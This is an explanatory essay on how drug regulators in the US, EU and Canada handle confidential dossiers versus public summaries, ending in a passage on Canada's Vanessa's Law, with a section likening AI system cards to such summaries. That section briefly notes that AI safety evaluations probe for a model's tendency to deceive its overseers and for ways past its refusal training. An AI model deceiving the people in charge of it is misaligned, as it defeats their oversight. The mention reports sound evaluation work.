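# Confidential regulatory dossiers and public summaries, from drug approval to AI oversight

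## What a regulator receives and what the public is shown

In most countries, a company that wants to sell a new medicine, medical device or pesticide must first persuade a government regulator that the product works and that its harms are acceptable. The company sends the regulator a dossier, the full set of documents and data that support the product. Officials study it for months before deciding. Everyone else, including doctors and patients, normally sees a public summary, which is any shorter account that the regulator or the company publishes.

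In 1977 a panel set up by the US health department urged lawmakers to put scientific data about new drugs in the public domain. A bill the next year included many of the panel's recommendations but never passed, according to *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025), a study by Ulrich and Lurie for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a US advocacy group that campaigns for more openness. The practical question is what outsiders can still check when the regulator holds the detail and the public gets a summary. This question now applies to AI too, because governments have begun to ask the developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, for evidence about the dangers of those models. A second question is whether an arrangement developed for drugs and pesticides suits these models.

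The major drug regulators receive nearly the same file in nearly the same format, but they handle it quite differently.

### What the company sends

Suppose a company has developed a new tablet to prevent heart attacks. It has run two large trials, each with 2,000 patients randomly assigned to the tablet or a placebo, and a dozen smaller studies of doses and side effects. The company now wants to sell the tablet in the United States, Europe and Canada.

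At every clinic in those trials, staff filled in a case report form for each patient: blood tests, other medicines, any illness since the last visit. The company turned the forms into participant-level data, the separate records of each person in the trial, and its statisticians computed every result from those records. Each participant generates several records, so they take up a large portion of a typical submission, as Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* (2019) points out. (Health Canada is the Canadian regulator.)

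For each trial the company then writes a clinical study report, which often runs to more than 1,000 pages. It describes the methods and results in full, with tables and figures. The appendices contain the protocol (the trial plan), a blank copy of the case report form, and the statistical analysis plan, in which the company's statisticians specify which comparisons they will make and how they will treat patients who drop out. Listings of each patient's data come at the end.

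Two shorter documents accompany the study reports. The clinical summary brings together the facts from all the studies. In the clinical overview, the company interprets the evidence and argues that the benefits outweigh the harms. Guidance from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards, suggests about 30 pages for the overview and 50 to 400 for the summary, not counting tables. The council also set the common format for the whole file, in which the overview is section 2.5, the summary 2.7 and the study reports 5.3. Other sections cover chemistry, manufacturing and animal studies.

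The company condenses thousands of completed forms into two very long reports, then a few hundred pages, then about thirty. At each step, someone at the company decides what to keep. Even if everyone is honest, a side effect that fills three tables in a study report may get half a sentence in the overview.

### Who reruns the numbers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to send participant-level data as electronic datasets, which its own statisticians can analyse and often do. An FDA handbook page from before 2009, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes a review as "likely to involve a reanalysis or an extension" of the company's work. A medical reviewer might look at a group of patients whom the company never analysed separately, or might disagree with the company about which patients the analysis should include. If the result differs from the company's, the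 medical reviewer passes it to the statistical reviewer and asks for further analysis.

A more recent case is Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The company had compared its treated patients with external controls, who were untreated patients from outside its trial. An FDA statistician compared those same controls with the placebo group from the therapy's only randomised trial. Neither group had received the therapy, so the two should have fared about equally. Citeline's *Sarepta’s External Controls Analysis Weakened By Elevidys Placebo Data Comparison* reports that the placebo patients did numerically better, and that the reviewer wrote that this called the comparability of the external group into question. Some of the apparent benefit in the company's comparison could therefore have come from the choice of controls, which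 a reader with only that comparison could not have discovered.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the whole European Union. Its scientific committee has relied chiefly on summaries and trial reports, in a format that does not allow anyone to break the figures down further, according to CenterWatch's *EMA Gears Up for Raw Data Review Pilot Program*. Companies send either aggregated results or patient data as PDF listings, and EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* acknowledges that this can hinder analysis and slow the evaluation. An assessor can read a PDF table of blood tests but can do very little with it in statistical software. An assessor who wants a different analysis usually asks the company and waits for its statisticians to answer.

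European regulators already have the legal power to demand the underlying data, but they have rarely made it central to their reviews. In July 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) started a pilot in which companies volunteer "raw data", which EMA (2022) defines as individual patient data in a structured electronic form, ready for re-analysis. Five applications had entered the pilot by December 2023, and the agency had selected thirteen by December 2025, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). EMA recommends dozens of medicines for approval every year, so the pilot has covered a small fraction of them.

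The early results are encouraging but limited. In the survey behind EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, 83% of respondents saw some added value in having the data from the start, for instance because they could answer some of their own questions without going back to the company. But the respondents had all taken part in a voluntary scheme with only five applications, and the percentage doesn't show how often rerunning an analysis would change a decision. The more informative finding is that respondents thought the data helped most with complicated files and with medicines whose balance of benefit and harm is in dispute, which are also the files on which outsiders would most want a second opinion.

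The European Commission's proposal for a new medicines law would change this by having companies routinely file patient-level data with a first application. The European Parliament has completed the last legislative step on that law, and most of its rules will apply 24 months after it enters into force, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *EU Pharma Package* (2026). EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gives 2028 as the date. In the meantime, the HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026) schedules a transition from the pilot to systematic submission over 2026 to 2028. The trade publication Pink Sheet calls such submission "US-style" in the headline *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*. Until the transition is complete, the FDA can routinely rerun a company's calculations, while the EMA usually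 has to trust them or ask the company for new ones.

### What each agency publishes

Suppose all three agencies approve the heart tablet. The FDA posts an approval package on its website. The package consists mainly of the FDA's own reviews, including statistical reviews, so an outsider can read that an FDA statistician recalculated a result and what the recalculation showed. The outsider cannot repeat the calculation because the package does not include the data. It also normally omits the company's clinical study reports. In 2018 the FDA launched a pilot to release some of these reports, hoping that companies would volunteer nine. It got one and ended the pilot in 2020. Since then it has replaced separate review documents with a single integrated review, which critics fear will obscure disagreements among reviewers, as Ulrich and Lurie note.

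The EMA also publishes its own account, the European Public Assessment Report, which sets out the scientific grounds for the decision. Under Policy 0070, it adds much of the company's clinical file: the overview, the summary, the study reports and three of their appendices (the protocol, the blank case report form and the statistical methods). EMA's *Clinical data publication* gives a target of publishing these documents within 60 days of the European Commission approving the medicine. Readers need an account to see them. In the published files, light blue boxes cover personal data, and black boxes cover the limited commercial details that the EMA accepts as confidential. The agency stopped publishing clinical files in late 2022 for everything except COVID-19 products, then resumed for medicines with new active substances whose assessment finished from September 2023 onwards, so the imaginary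 tablet would qualify.

Health Canada releases almost the same set of clinical documents through an online portal. It aims to post them within 120 days of starting the process. Its 2019 guidance describes a four-year phase-in that starts with new active substances and ends with generic drugs. Health Canada also writes a short explanation of its decisions on new drugs.

None of the three publishes participant-level data. Ulrich and Lurie describe the EMA's policy as covering individual patient data, but the agency's list of what it publishes includes none. Health Canada says it leaves out patient records because they contain so much personal detail that anonymising them takes considerable resources and removes much of their research value. It points researchers to a separate route under Canada's Privacy Act. The study reports it releases still describe serious side effects in individual patients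 in their main text.

| Layer of the file | What the regulator has | What the public gets by default |
|---|---|---|
| Participant-level data | FDA: datasets it can analyse. EMA: mostly PDF listings. Health Canada: listings and forms | Nothing from any of the three |
| Clinical study reports | All three receive them | EMA and Health Canada publish them with redactions; the FDA does not |
| Clinical summary and overview | All three receive them | EMA and Health Canada publish them; the FDA does not |
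| The regulator's own review | Each agency writes one | All three publish a version |
| Manufacturing details | All three receive them | Nothing beyond what a published review mentions |

Ulrich and Lurie cite a count showing that, by April 2021, the EMA had released clinical data of this kind for 147 products since 2015, Health Canada for 73 since 2019, and the FDA, on its own initiative, for one.

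Much of the gap between what a regulator receives and what the public sees comes from how each system classifies the same document. US law requires the FDA to protect confidential commercial information, meaning business information whose release could harm the company, and the agency has long read that duty broadly. The EMA generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential, though a study report may contain passages that are. Under Canadian regulations, the clinical part of the file stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made its final decision.

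Regulators differ more in what they disclose when a drug fails. Canadian rules lift confidentiality after a rejection as well as after an approval. The EMA's policy also applies whatever the outcome, and it aims to publish within 150 days when a company withdraws its application. The FDA traditionally disclosed nothing about a drug it had not approved. It sent the company a complete response letter, which explains why the FDA cannot approve the application as it stands, and let the company decide whether to share it. In July 2025 the agency opened a database of more than 200 such letters, most of them already public because the drugs had later won approval. In September it added 89 letters about unapproved drugs and promised to release new ones as it sends them. Ulrich and Lurie welcome the change but doubt that it has a clear legal basis, since FDA regulations still bar the agency from acknowledging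 most unapproved applications. The rule keeps little secret in practice. FDA researchers found that companies had themselves announced 97.6% of the new applications they filed in 2016.

Outsiders can also request unpublished documents. The EMA accepts requests for any document it holds and sends the result to the requester, according to *Showcasing EMA's Clinical Data Publication and use by researchers* (2025) by Henry-Eude, who heads the agency's transparency department. In the US, outsiders can file requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but the process is slow for anyone who wants more than a few pages. The FDA received nearly 12,000 requests in the 2024 fiscal year. It dealt with about 30% of the complex ones within the 20 working days the law allows, and ended the year with 3,967 requests and appeals outstanding.

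### Four things an outsider might check

People who ask for "transparency" can want different things, and a document that provides one of them may be useless for another. It helps to ask what a sceptical outsider would do with the file on the heart tablet.

A reader of the public summary might begin by asking whether it is complete. The company may have run three large trials and mentioned two, or promised in the protocol to measure deaths and published results only for hospital visits. To find out, she needs to compare the summary with the protocol or with a trial registry, a public database where companies list their trials. Registries are incomplete. By a US government count that Ulrich and Lurie cite, results were reported late for 1,165 of the 2,851 trials whose results had to be reported by law. It can also be hard to match an FDA review to its registry entries. Ulrich and Lurie looked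 at 14 randomly chosen FDA approvals from 2024 and 2025 and found the trials' registry numbers in nine.

She might next check the arithmetic. Suppose the public summary of one trial reports heart attacks in 10.6% of patients on the tablet and 13.3% of those on placebo, a reduction of about a fifth. The study report gives the counts, 100 of 940 patients and 130 of 980, so she can confirm the percentages. Only the participant-level data can show whether 100 patients in the tablet group really had heart attacks.

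Even if the numbers are correct, the conclusion might not hold under another analysis, so she would want to check. Each group started with 1,000 people. Sixty left the tablet group before the end and only 20 left the placebo group, and the company's calculation ignores all of them. If all 80 had gone on to have heart attacks, the figures would be 160 in 1,000 on the tablet and 150 in 1,000 on placebo, and the benefit would disappear. That assumption is extreme, and no statistician would make it the main analysis, but it shows how much the result depends on people missing from the summary. She can run this crude check with the study report. A fairer one would estimate each person's risk from their condition when they left, which requires the records. The FDA statistician's work on Elevidys was a check of this kind.

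Last, she may ask whether repeating the test gives the same result. A new trial with new patients can expose problems that reanalyzing the old data cannot, such as an unlucky draw of patients or a flaw in how clinics diagnosed heart attacks. It is also expensive and takes years, and once doctors believe the tablet works, they may refuse to give anyone a placebo. Publishing the protocol lets others copy the trial but does not fund it. The company's second large trial is a partial substitute, though the same company ran it.

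### The equivalent file for an AI model

A frontier AI model is a program, trained on enormous quantities of text and other data, that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The developer doesn't program these abilities by hand, so it has to test the finished model to learn what it can do. A safety evaluation tests whether the model has a dangerous ability or tendency, or whether its safeguards hold. Testers might ask it several hundred questions about growing a dangerous virus, or connect it to a replica of a company's network and see whether it breaks in. They repeat the tasks, keep a transcript of every attempt, and have people or other programs mark the transcripts. Other evaluations look for a tendency to deceive the people in charge of the model, or try to get past the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. When the developer releases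 the model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests, scores and risks and gives the developer's own judgment that the release is acceptable. The questions, transcripts and marking rules mostly stay with the developer, though government institutes and outside testing firms sometimes see part of them or run their own tests. A system card is a public summary like a drug regulator's report, but the company under scrutiny writes it, and in many countries no regulator holds the full file behind it. Some AI laws oblige developers to send officials a fuller account, and some of these also bind the officials to secrecy.

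## The case for keeping the file with the regulator

Until 2025 the FDA and the drug industry mostly agreed that the detailed file should stay inside the agency. The FDA's scientists are experts who already rerun the company's analyses and can refuse approval until they get the studies they want. On this view, outside readers add little to the checking, and giving them access harms the firm that paid for the trials and the patients who took part.

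### What openness could cost

Suppose the maker of the heart tablet spent $300 million on its two large trials. A rival with a similar molecule could read the study reports and learn which dose caused bleeding, which patients benefited most and which measure of success the FDA accepted. It could then skip some of its own early studies. US law stops a generic manufacturer from relying on the original company's data for some years after approval, but in a country without such a rule, a rival could use the original company's trials in its own application.

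In April 2026, lawyers at Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of a drug company they did not name. According to BioSpace (2026), they complained that a rejection letter the agency had published, to Immedica Pharma, gave "a roadmap to competitors on how to achieve FDA approval". The FDA agrees that rivals learn from such letters but considers this a benefit. When it promised in September 2025 to publish new letters promptly, it said they would help developers "avoid common missteps". Fewer companies may want to go first if rivals can learn from their rejections, but if the letters stay confidential, patients may volunteer for a trial that repeats a mistake the FDA has already seen.

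Privacy is a separate worry, and removing patients' names doesn't always protect it. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, identified the governor of Massachusetts in hospital records that had no names by matching birth date, sex and postcode against the voter roll. Trials in rare diseases carry a greater risk because they have so few patients. A study report might describe a nine-year-old boy at a particular hospital whose liver failed in his third week on the drug, and his neighbours could recognise him without his name. His parents agreed to share those details with researchers and regulators, and they might have refused if they had expected the details to become public.

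Companies also consult the FDA long before they apply, asking whether a planned trial would satisfy the agency or what to make of an odd blood result. Ulrich and Lurie note that the agency releases the minutes of these meetings only in the approval package, so they stay private if the drug fails. Companies would probably be less candid if they expected rivals and shareholders to read the minutes. Some lawyers see a similar danger in publishing rejection letters as soon as the FDA sends them. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, points to coverage of a June conference talk under a headline warning that the practice may "hinder discussion with sponsors" (the companies that apply).

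The argument that openness drives firms away is plausible for informal conversations but weak for the dossier, because a company that wants approval has to send its trial data whoever else may see them. Food offers a little evidence, because companies there have a choice. Under the formal petition process for a new additive, anyone can request the human and animal studies. A company can instead declare the ingredient "generally recognized as safe" on its own authority. Ulrich and Lurie report that in the 2024 fiscal year the FDA received 12 petitions for food and colour additives and 73 notices of such declarations. The notices are voluntary, so the true number of declarations is higher. These figures fit the argument, but the second route is also far easier, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

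Redaction also takes staff time. Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, was interested in publishing rejection letters, and an official went through about 100 to see whether the agency could release some of them, according to Brennan's *Why Doesn't FDA Publicly Disclose All NDAs and BLAs?* (2019). Nothing came of it. Gottlieb later wrote that industry objections had never been the issue and that redacting the letters would take too many people. In another message he asked whether this was the best use of "scarce medical reviewer time". Reviewers who redact letters have less time to review new drugs. The agency also has fewer people for the job since it cut most of its freedom-of-information offices in spring 2025, though it later reinstated some staff. The experts Ulrich and Lurie interviewed didn't think AI was reliable enough to redact without a person checking.

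Finally, a long table of side effects can mislead people who aren't used to reading one. Trial staff record every illness, including colds and broken legs, in both the drug and placebo groups. If 30 of 1,000 people died on a heart tablet and 32 of 1,000 on the placebo, someone who sees only the first number may stop taking a drug that didn't raise the death rate. Something similar happened with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a US database of unverified reports of illness after vaccination. During the Covid-19 pandemic, campaigners cited its death reports as deaths that vaccines had caused, although a report shows only that a death followed a vaccination.

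### What US law lets the FDA disclose

Outsiders use the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 to request FDA documents. Exemption 4, one of the Act's nine exemptions, allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it got from someone outside the government. Congress didn't define "confidential". From 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington generally counted information as confidential only if the agency showed that releasing it would probably damage the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future.

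The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps, and a supermarket trade group fought the request. The Court held, six to three, that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is required. The other three justices would have kept a requirement of genuine harm.

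This test is much easier for a drug company to meet. The company must show that it keeps its study reports to itself, and it can point to FDA rules that promise confidentiality, but it no longer has to show that a rival would gain from the reports. Harm still matters, because a 2016 amendment lets an agency withhold material only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a journalist sought material from the trials of an earlier Duchenne drug from Sarepta, the maker of Elevidys. A federal appeals court in New York found that this condition was met because release would harm the company's own commercial interests, and it let the redactions stand. EU courts have been much less receptive to the same argument.

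Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information, but other laws require it to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to release a company's confidential information without legal authority, and section 301(j) of the main US drug statute separately bans revealing trade secrets. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff who is now a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, told an industry convention in June 2026 that a staff member who let confidential information slip could face criminal liability. This makes it safer for a junior official to redact too much than too little.

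The FDA's own rules also bar it from acknowledging an unapproved application until it sends an approval letter or the company makes the filing public. The agency can't easily contradict the company, and Ulrich and Lurie know of no case in which the FDA corrected a company's misrepresentation of its data during a review. Even after a company announces its application, the regulation bars release of the data before approval, except for selected summaries that the commissioner may disclose when a particular issue needs public discussion.

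### Rejection letters as a test

Confidentiality is harder to justify for the complete response letter. In it, FDA officials explain their reasons in prose, usually needing only group totals to make their point, so privacy and lay misreading are weak reasons to withhold it. The arguments about rivals, reviewers' time and the law still apply.

Complete response letters are fairly recent. The FDA used to send "approvable" and "not approvable" letters, and in 2004, in *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug; Complete Response Letter*, it proposed replacing both. In 2010 an internal task force suggested publishing the new letters, but industry objected and the agency did not act, so companies continued to decide for themselves what to tell the public.

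In 2015 FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie published a study in the BMJ that showed how companies used that freedom. (Lurie later moved to the Center for Science in the Public Interest and co-wrote the transparency study with Ulrich.) They examined 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, 48 for ordinary drugs and 13 for biological products (Karst and Torrente 2015, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*). They split the letters into 687 separate statements of what was wrong, about 11 per letter, and looked for each one in the company's press release.

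FDA researchers found that company press releases included 93, or 14%, of the statements in the agency's complete response letters. RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, gives the detailed counts. The press releases covered 30 of 191 statements about whether the drug worked and 22 of 150 about safety. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and the companies mentioned this in 19 cases. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients on the drug, and one company disclosed this. Companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and for another 21% they issued one that matched nothing in the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015).

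The industry could fairly reply that a press release is a notice to investors, who don't need every remark about labelling or a factory inspection. The 14% gives each statement equal weight, so it probably makes companies look worse than a weighted count would. It also measures omission, so the FDA went further than the study did when it cited it in July 2025 to support a claim that companies "often misrepresent" the agency's reasons. These points do little to excuse leaving out the deaths or the missing trials. A patient waiting for one of those drugs would want to know that more people had died on it, and an investor would want to know that approval required another trial.

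Confidentiality also limited the study. The researchers released only totals, and the letters stayed secret, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015). A doctor who read about the six companies that left out higher death rates couldn't find out which drugs they made. Outsiders also couldn't check how the researchers had matched the statements.

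### Publication, a petition and a pause

Marty Makary, the commissioner from 2025 to 2026, reversed the FDA's position. The letters the agency published in July 2025 were mostly a convenience, since they concerned drugs that had already won approval. The September batch was the real change because it covered pending or withdrawn applications. The agency left company names visible but redacted trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details. It cited a presidential order telling agencies to release influential scientific information. But an executive order cannot override a statute, and the FDA had not rewritten the regulation on unapproved applications.

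Ritu Baral, an analyst at TD Cowen, told BioSpace that investors' reaction to the policy had been "unanimously positive". Disc Medicine adapted by publishing its own letter when it announced the rejection of a rare-disease drug in February 2026, and its chief executive welcomed the new standard, as BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* describes. After the FDA published the rejection of Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne, the company complained that it had had no warning and that the agency had misinterpreted its results, but readers could at least compare the two accounts.

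In the Covington petition of 20 April 2026, the unnamed company asked the FDA to stop publishing the letters, calling the practice unlawful. It also asked for a procedure under which the agency would warn a company before release, give it 10 days to object and explain in writing if it went ahead anyway. Jungman's account suggests why the FDA had no such procedure. In her time, officials considered letting companies negotiate redactions but decided they couldn't staff it. She said Makary's FDA solved the problem by leaving that step out. The petitioner's lawyers listed several letters that they thought still contained confidential material. They were arguing for a client, but their complaint supports Gottlieb's old point that careful redaction takes staff.

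The legal objection also has support outside the industry. Jungman called the release of some letters "just not legal", and Ulrich and Lurie share the doubt, although they want every letter published. The FDA has since asked Congress for explicit authority and announced a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. Peter Dickos, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, took the request to Congress as a sign that the agency sees a weakness in its position.

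Meanwhile, the last letter the FDA posted before a break in publication was dated 22 April, two days after the petition. In July a health department spokesperson confirmed to Fierce Biotech that the agency had "temporarily paused" the releases. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026) reports that the agency posted 14 more days later, on 10 July, covering the gap back to 23 April. Dickos said he couldn't tell whether the petition, Makary's departure in May, both or neither had caused the pause.

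Later accounts conflict. On 28 October Josh Morrison, president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, wrote in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* that the agency had moved on from the pause fairly quickly. On 12 November Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported what looked like another halt. Both could be right if the FDA stopped again in between. The FDA had until 17 October to answer the petition, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). It had planned to propose the new rule that month, though Eglovitch warns that agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. Even a proposal published on time would need public comment and a final version. So in December 2026 a company that receives a rejection letter can't be sure whether the public will see it.

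### Which secrets companies keep

The FDA's rule on keeping an application's existence confidential assumes that companies want to hide their filings. To check this, FDA researchers searched press releases, filings with the US financial regulator and other media for 249 applications submitted between 2010 and 2016. According to The Center for Biosimilars' *Should the FDA Disclose New Filings for Drugs, Biologics, and Biosimilars?*, companies had disclosed 222 of them, half within six days of submission. The share disclosed rose from 87.5% in 2010 to 97.6% in 2016. Robert Steinbrook, an editor at the journal that published the research, asked why the FDA should treat as confidential what most companies had already announced.

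Those companies seem to have no good answer. The Argus Leader ruling, which otherwise suits the industry well, works against them here because they plainly don't keep the information private. The other 2.4% may have a better claim. The study counted only new active ingredients and biological products, whose makers usually have reason to publicize them. A small private firm with a new version of an old drug has less reason to do so. The Covington petitioner surveyed other drugmakers and found that some of the published letters concerned applications that nobody had announced. The petitioner is an interested party, but the finding doesn't contradict the 97.6%, because the letters cover a wider range of products. The FDA could protect these firms without a blanket presumption by publishing letters only where the company has already disclosed its application.

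Companies are much less open about bad news. When an application is too incomplete to review, the FDA sends a refuse-to-file letter. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* covers 103 of these letters from 2008 to 2017. Companies had disclosed 16 of them (15.5%) and 35 of the 644 reasons in the letters, counting partial mentions. Companies therefore announce nearly all their filings but few of their refusals, and confidentiality now mainly lets them choose which news to make public.

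The claim about rivals still holds for particular passages, such as those describing a manufacturing method or trial design that a competitor could copy. Dickos has pointed out that the planned rule may not address this, because it deals with the existence of an application, while the dispute over Immedica's letter is about the letter's contents. Giving companies 10 days to object would address much of that complaint without keeping the rest of the letter secret, but it would require staff that Gottlieb and Jungman said the FDA didn't have. Congress could pay for them when it renews the law behind the FDA's drug-review fees, which is due by the end of September 2027.

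## The case for publishing the file after the decision

Researchers who want open files generally accept that a regulator may keep a dossier private while it is deciding. They want the dossier published afterwards, with limited redactions, whether the regulator approved or rejected the application. Many of them have worked with Cochrane, an international network that combines trial results into reviews used by doctors and health services. Peter Doshi, a researcher at the University of Maryland and an editor at the BMJ, has made the same case to regulators in Europe and North America.

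### Volunteers, journals and regulators

Their moral argument starts with the people in the trials. A woman who joins the heart tablet trial may get a drug that harms her or only a placebo, and she usually agrees partly because the results may help later patients. If the detailed results stay in an archive, she has taken that risk mainly for the company, which paid for the trial but could not have run it without volunteers. This argument is strong for protocols and result tables but weaker for participant-level data, because she may not want strangers studying her medical history.

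Doctors mostly learn about a trial from a journal article of perhaps ten pages. In 2000 the New England Journal of Medicine published a large trial of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. Three patients on the drug had heart attacks that the article left out, although Merck had told the FDA about them before the article appeared. Merck said these heart attacks happened after the cut-off date for the analysis. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it.

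Published articles can also report a different main outcome from the one a trial set out to measure. Lawsuits over gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that its maker promoted for other conditions, made internal company documents public. Researchers compared them with 12 published trials and found that in eight, the main outcome in the article differed from the one in the protocol, a change that anyone with the protocol could have noticed. Publishing dossiers would not have exposed every such case, though, because these trials tested uses that the FDA had not approved, and regulators may never see a trial that is not used to support an application.

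Regulators see far more of the evidence on a drug than doctors do, but they can still misjudge it. The EU approved the anti-obesity drug rimonabant in 2006. A year later the FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously against it, citing depression and suicidal thoughts among patients, and in October 2008 the EMA recommended suspending it. Regulators with much the same evidence had reached opposite conclusions. A European doctor who wanted to judge for herself had only the EMA's summary and the journal articles.

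### How the EMA opened its files

In June 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the EMA for the study reports and protocols of 15 trials of the anti-obesity drugs rimonabant and orlistat. The agency refused. It argued that release would harm the companies' commercial interests, that redaction would take too much work, and that the redacted documents would be worthless to the researchers.

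The two complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies. The Ombudsman inspected the documents, concluded that they held no commercially confidential information, and in 2010 found that the refusal was maladministration. The EMA agreed to release them more than three years after the request. Rimonabant had left the market by then, so the case shows how slow access could be but not whether outsiders would have caught the problem sooner.

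The EMA then adopted Policy 0043, which still governs requests for documents. Between 2010 and 2012 the agency received 457 requests and granted about two-thirds of them, in a median of 26 days. Large files took much longer. Doshi and Tom Jefferson, a Cochrane researcher, filed 12 requests between 2011 and 2015 and waited a median of 301 days. Since 2018 the agency has accepted requests only from EU citizens and legal residents, which excludes most researchers in the United States.

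A European researcher who requests documents from EMA today is unlikely to be refused outright but may still wait a long time. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) lists 732 new requests in 2025. The agency closed 475 that year, including some from earlier years, and released all or part of what the requester wanted in 309 cases. It refused 14, ten of them to protect commercial interests. Most of the others concerned documents it did not hold or lapsed because the requester withdrew or never clarified the request. Work had not started on another 421 requests.

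### The companies go to court

Drug companies challenged the policy, and two of the cases reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. PTC Therapeutics wanted to stop the EMA from releasing a study report on Translarna, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. The EMA planned to black out some passages, such as certain laboratory methods, but the companies wanted a general presumption of confidentiality, which would have let the agency withhold the whole class of documents without examining each one.

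Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the Court, sided with the companies in 2019, but the judges did not follow him. In January 2020 they held that an agency may use a general presumption in some circumstances but never has to, and that the EMA was entitled to go through the reports passage by passage. A company that wants a passage withheld must explain how releasing it would cause reasonably foreseeable harm to the company's commercial interests, and a general claim that a rival might misuse the data is not enough.

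Pink Sheet's *Big Win For EMA On Transparency* calls the outcome a major victory for the agency and a big disappointment for industry. The American court in *Seife*, which also concerned a Duchenne drug, accepted commercial harm as a reason for secrecy, while the European judges asked which sentence would cause the harm, and how. But they were upholding the EMA's choice to be open, and the ruling doesn't clearly settle what would happen if a more secretive agency relied on the presumption of confidentiality.

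### Publishing without waiting for a request

Policy 0070, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted in 2014, lets outsiders read files without having to request them and wait. Publication began in October 2016, and EMA reports that it posted 54 files on 50 medicines in the first year.

Publication then stopped for several years. The break began at the end of 2018, and the EMA's board confirmed a suspension in December 2022. EMA's *Communication and stakeholders* attributes the break to the agency's move from London to the Netherlands because of Brexit, and then to the pandemic. The EMA still published the COVID-19 files, so it could publish files when it considered them urgent. It could cut the publication scheme when staff were short, whereas a legal duty to answer requests is harder to suspend.

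The first files after the restart appeared in January 2024 and covered only new active substances. From April 2025, publication extended to the other new applications, including failed and withdrawn ones, and to new uses for existing medicines. Generic drugs and close copies of biological medicines remain excluded. The EMA considered working through the backlog of older files in order but judged this too expensive. In a 2024 presentation, it proposed publishing them on request. An old drug that millions of people take may therefore have no published file until a researcher asks for it and waits their turn.

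In 2025 the agency published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures (a procedure is one application, or one request to change an existing approval). They totaled 2,439,274 pages, or about 26,500 per procedure. Study reports and their appendices made up nearly 98% of the pages, while the clinical overviews made up only 7,614 pages. The number of documents was roughly the same as in 2024, even though the policy now covers more applications. Some of the newly covered files may not have been published yet, since the agency publishes them only after a decision.

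### Who holds the black pen

The company first proposes which passages could identify a patient and which it considers commercially confidential, and it must justify the commercial ones. The EMA reviews the proposal and recommends changes, the company sends a revised version, and the agency publishes it. According to the presentation, this review could take at most 84 days. Companies usually also publish a report, through the EMA, on how they concealed patients' identities and how much less useful this made the documents. In 40 of the 92 procedures in 2025 they judged the risk of identification in broad terms such as high or low, in 31 they calculated a probability, and in 17 they did some of each. The remaining four contained no personal data.

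Few of the redactions protect commercial information. In the scheme's first year, such redactions made up 0.01% of the published material, a figure Health Canada later cited in response to critics. At that rate, the 2025 output would contain about 240 pages' worth of commercial redactions.

Even a low percentage of redactions can hide something that matters, as with the hepatitis C drugs Sovaldi and Harvoni. US and Canadian researchers asked all three agencies for the files on these drugs. Most redactions in the study reports covered names, contact details and patient numbers. But Health Canada also blacked out the narratives of deaths and serious side effects, to protect privacy. A narrative might show that a patient who died of liver failure had been drinking heavily or had taken another drug. Without the narratives, an outsider can count the deaths but can't easily judge whether the drug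 caused them.

Participant-level data remains unpublished. When the EMA adopted Policy 0070, it planned to release this data in a second phase, but more than ten years later that phase has not begun. The plan probably explains why Ulrich and Lurie describe the policy as covering participant-level data.

### Canada: a law, a lawsuit and a portal

Canada's rules grew out of the death in 2000 of Vanessa Young, a 15-year-old who collapsed after taking Prepulsid, a stomach drug. Her father, Terence Young, campaigned for stricter drug laws and later entered Parliament. The Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2014, usually called Vanessa's Law, let the health minister share a company's confidential information with certain outsiders without the company's consent if this would protect or promote health. It also let the government write regulations specifying when clinical information stops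 being confidential.

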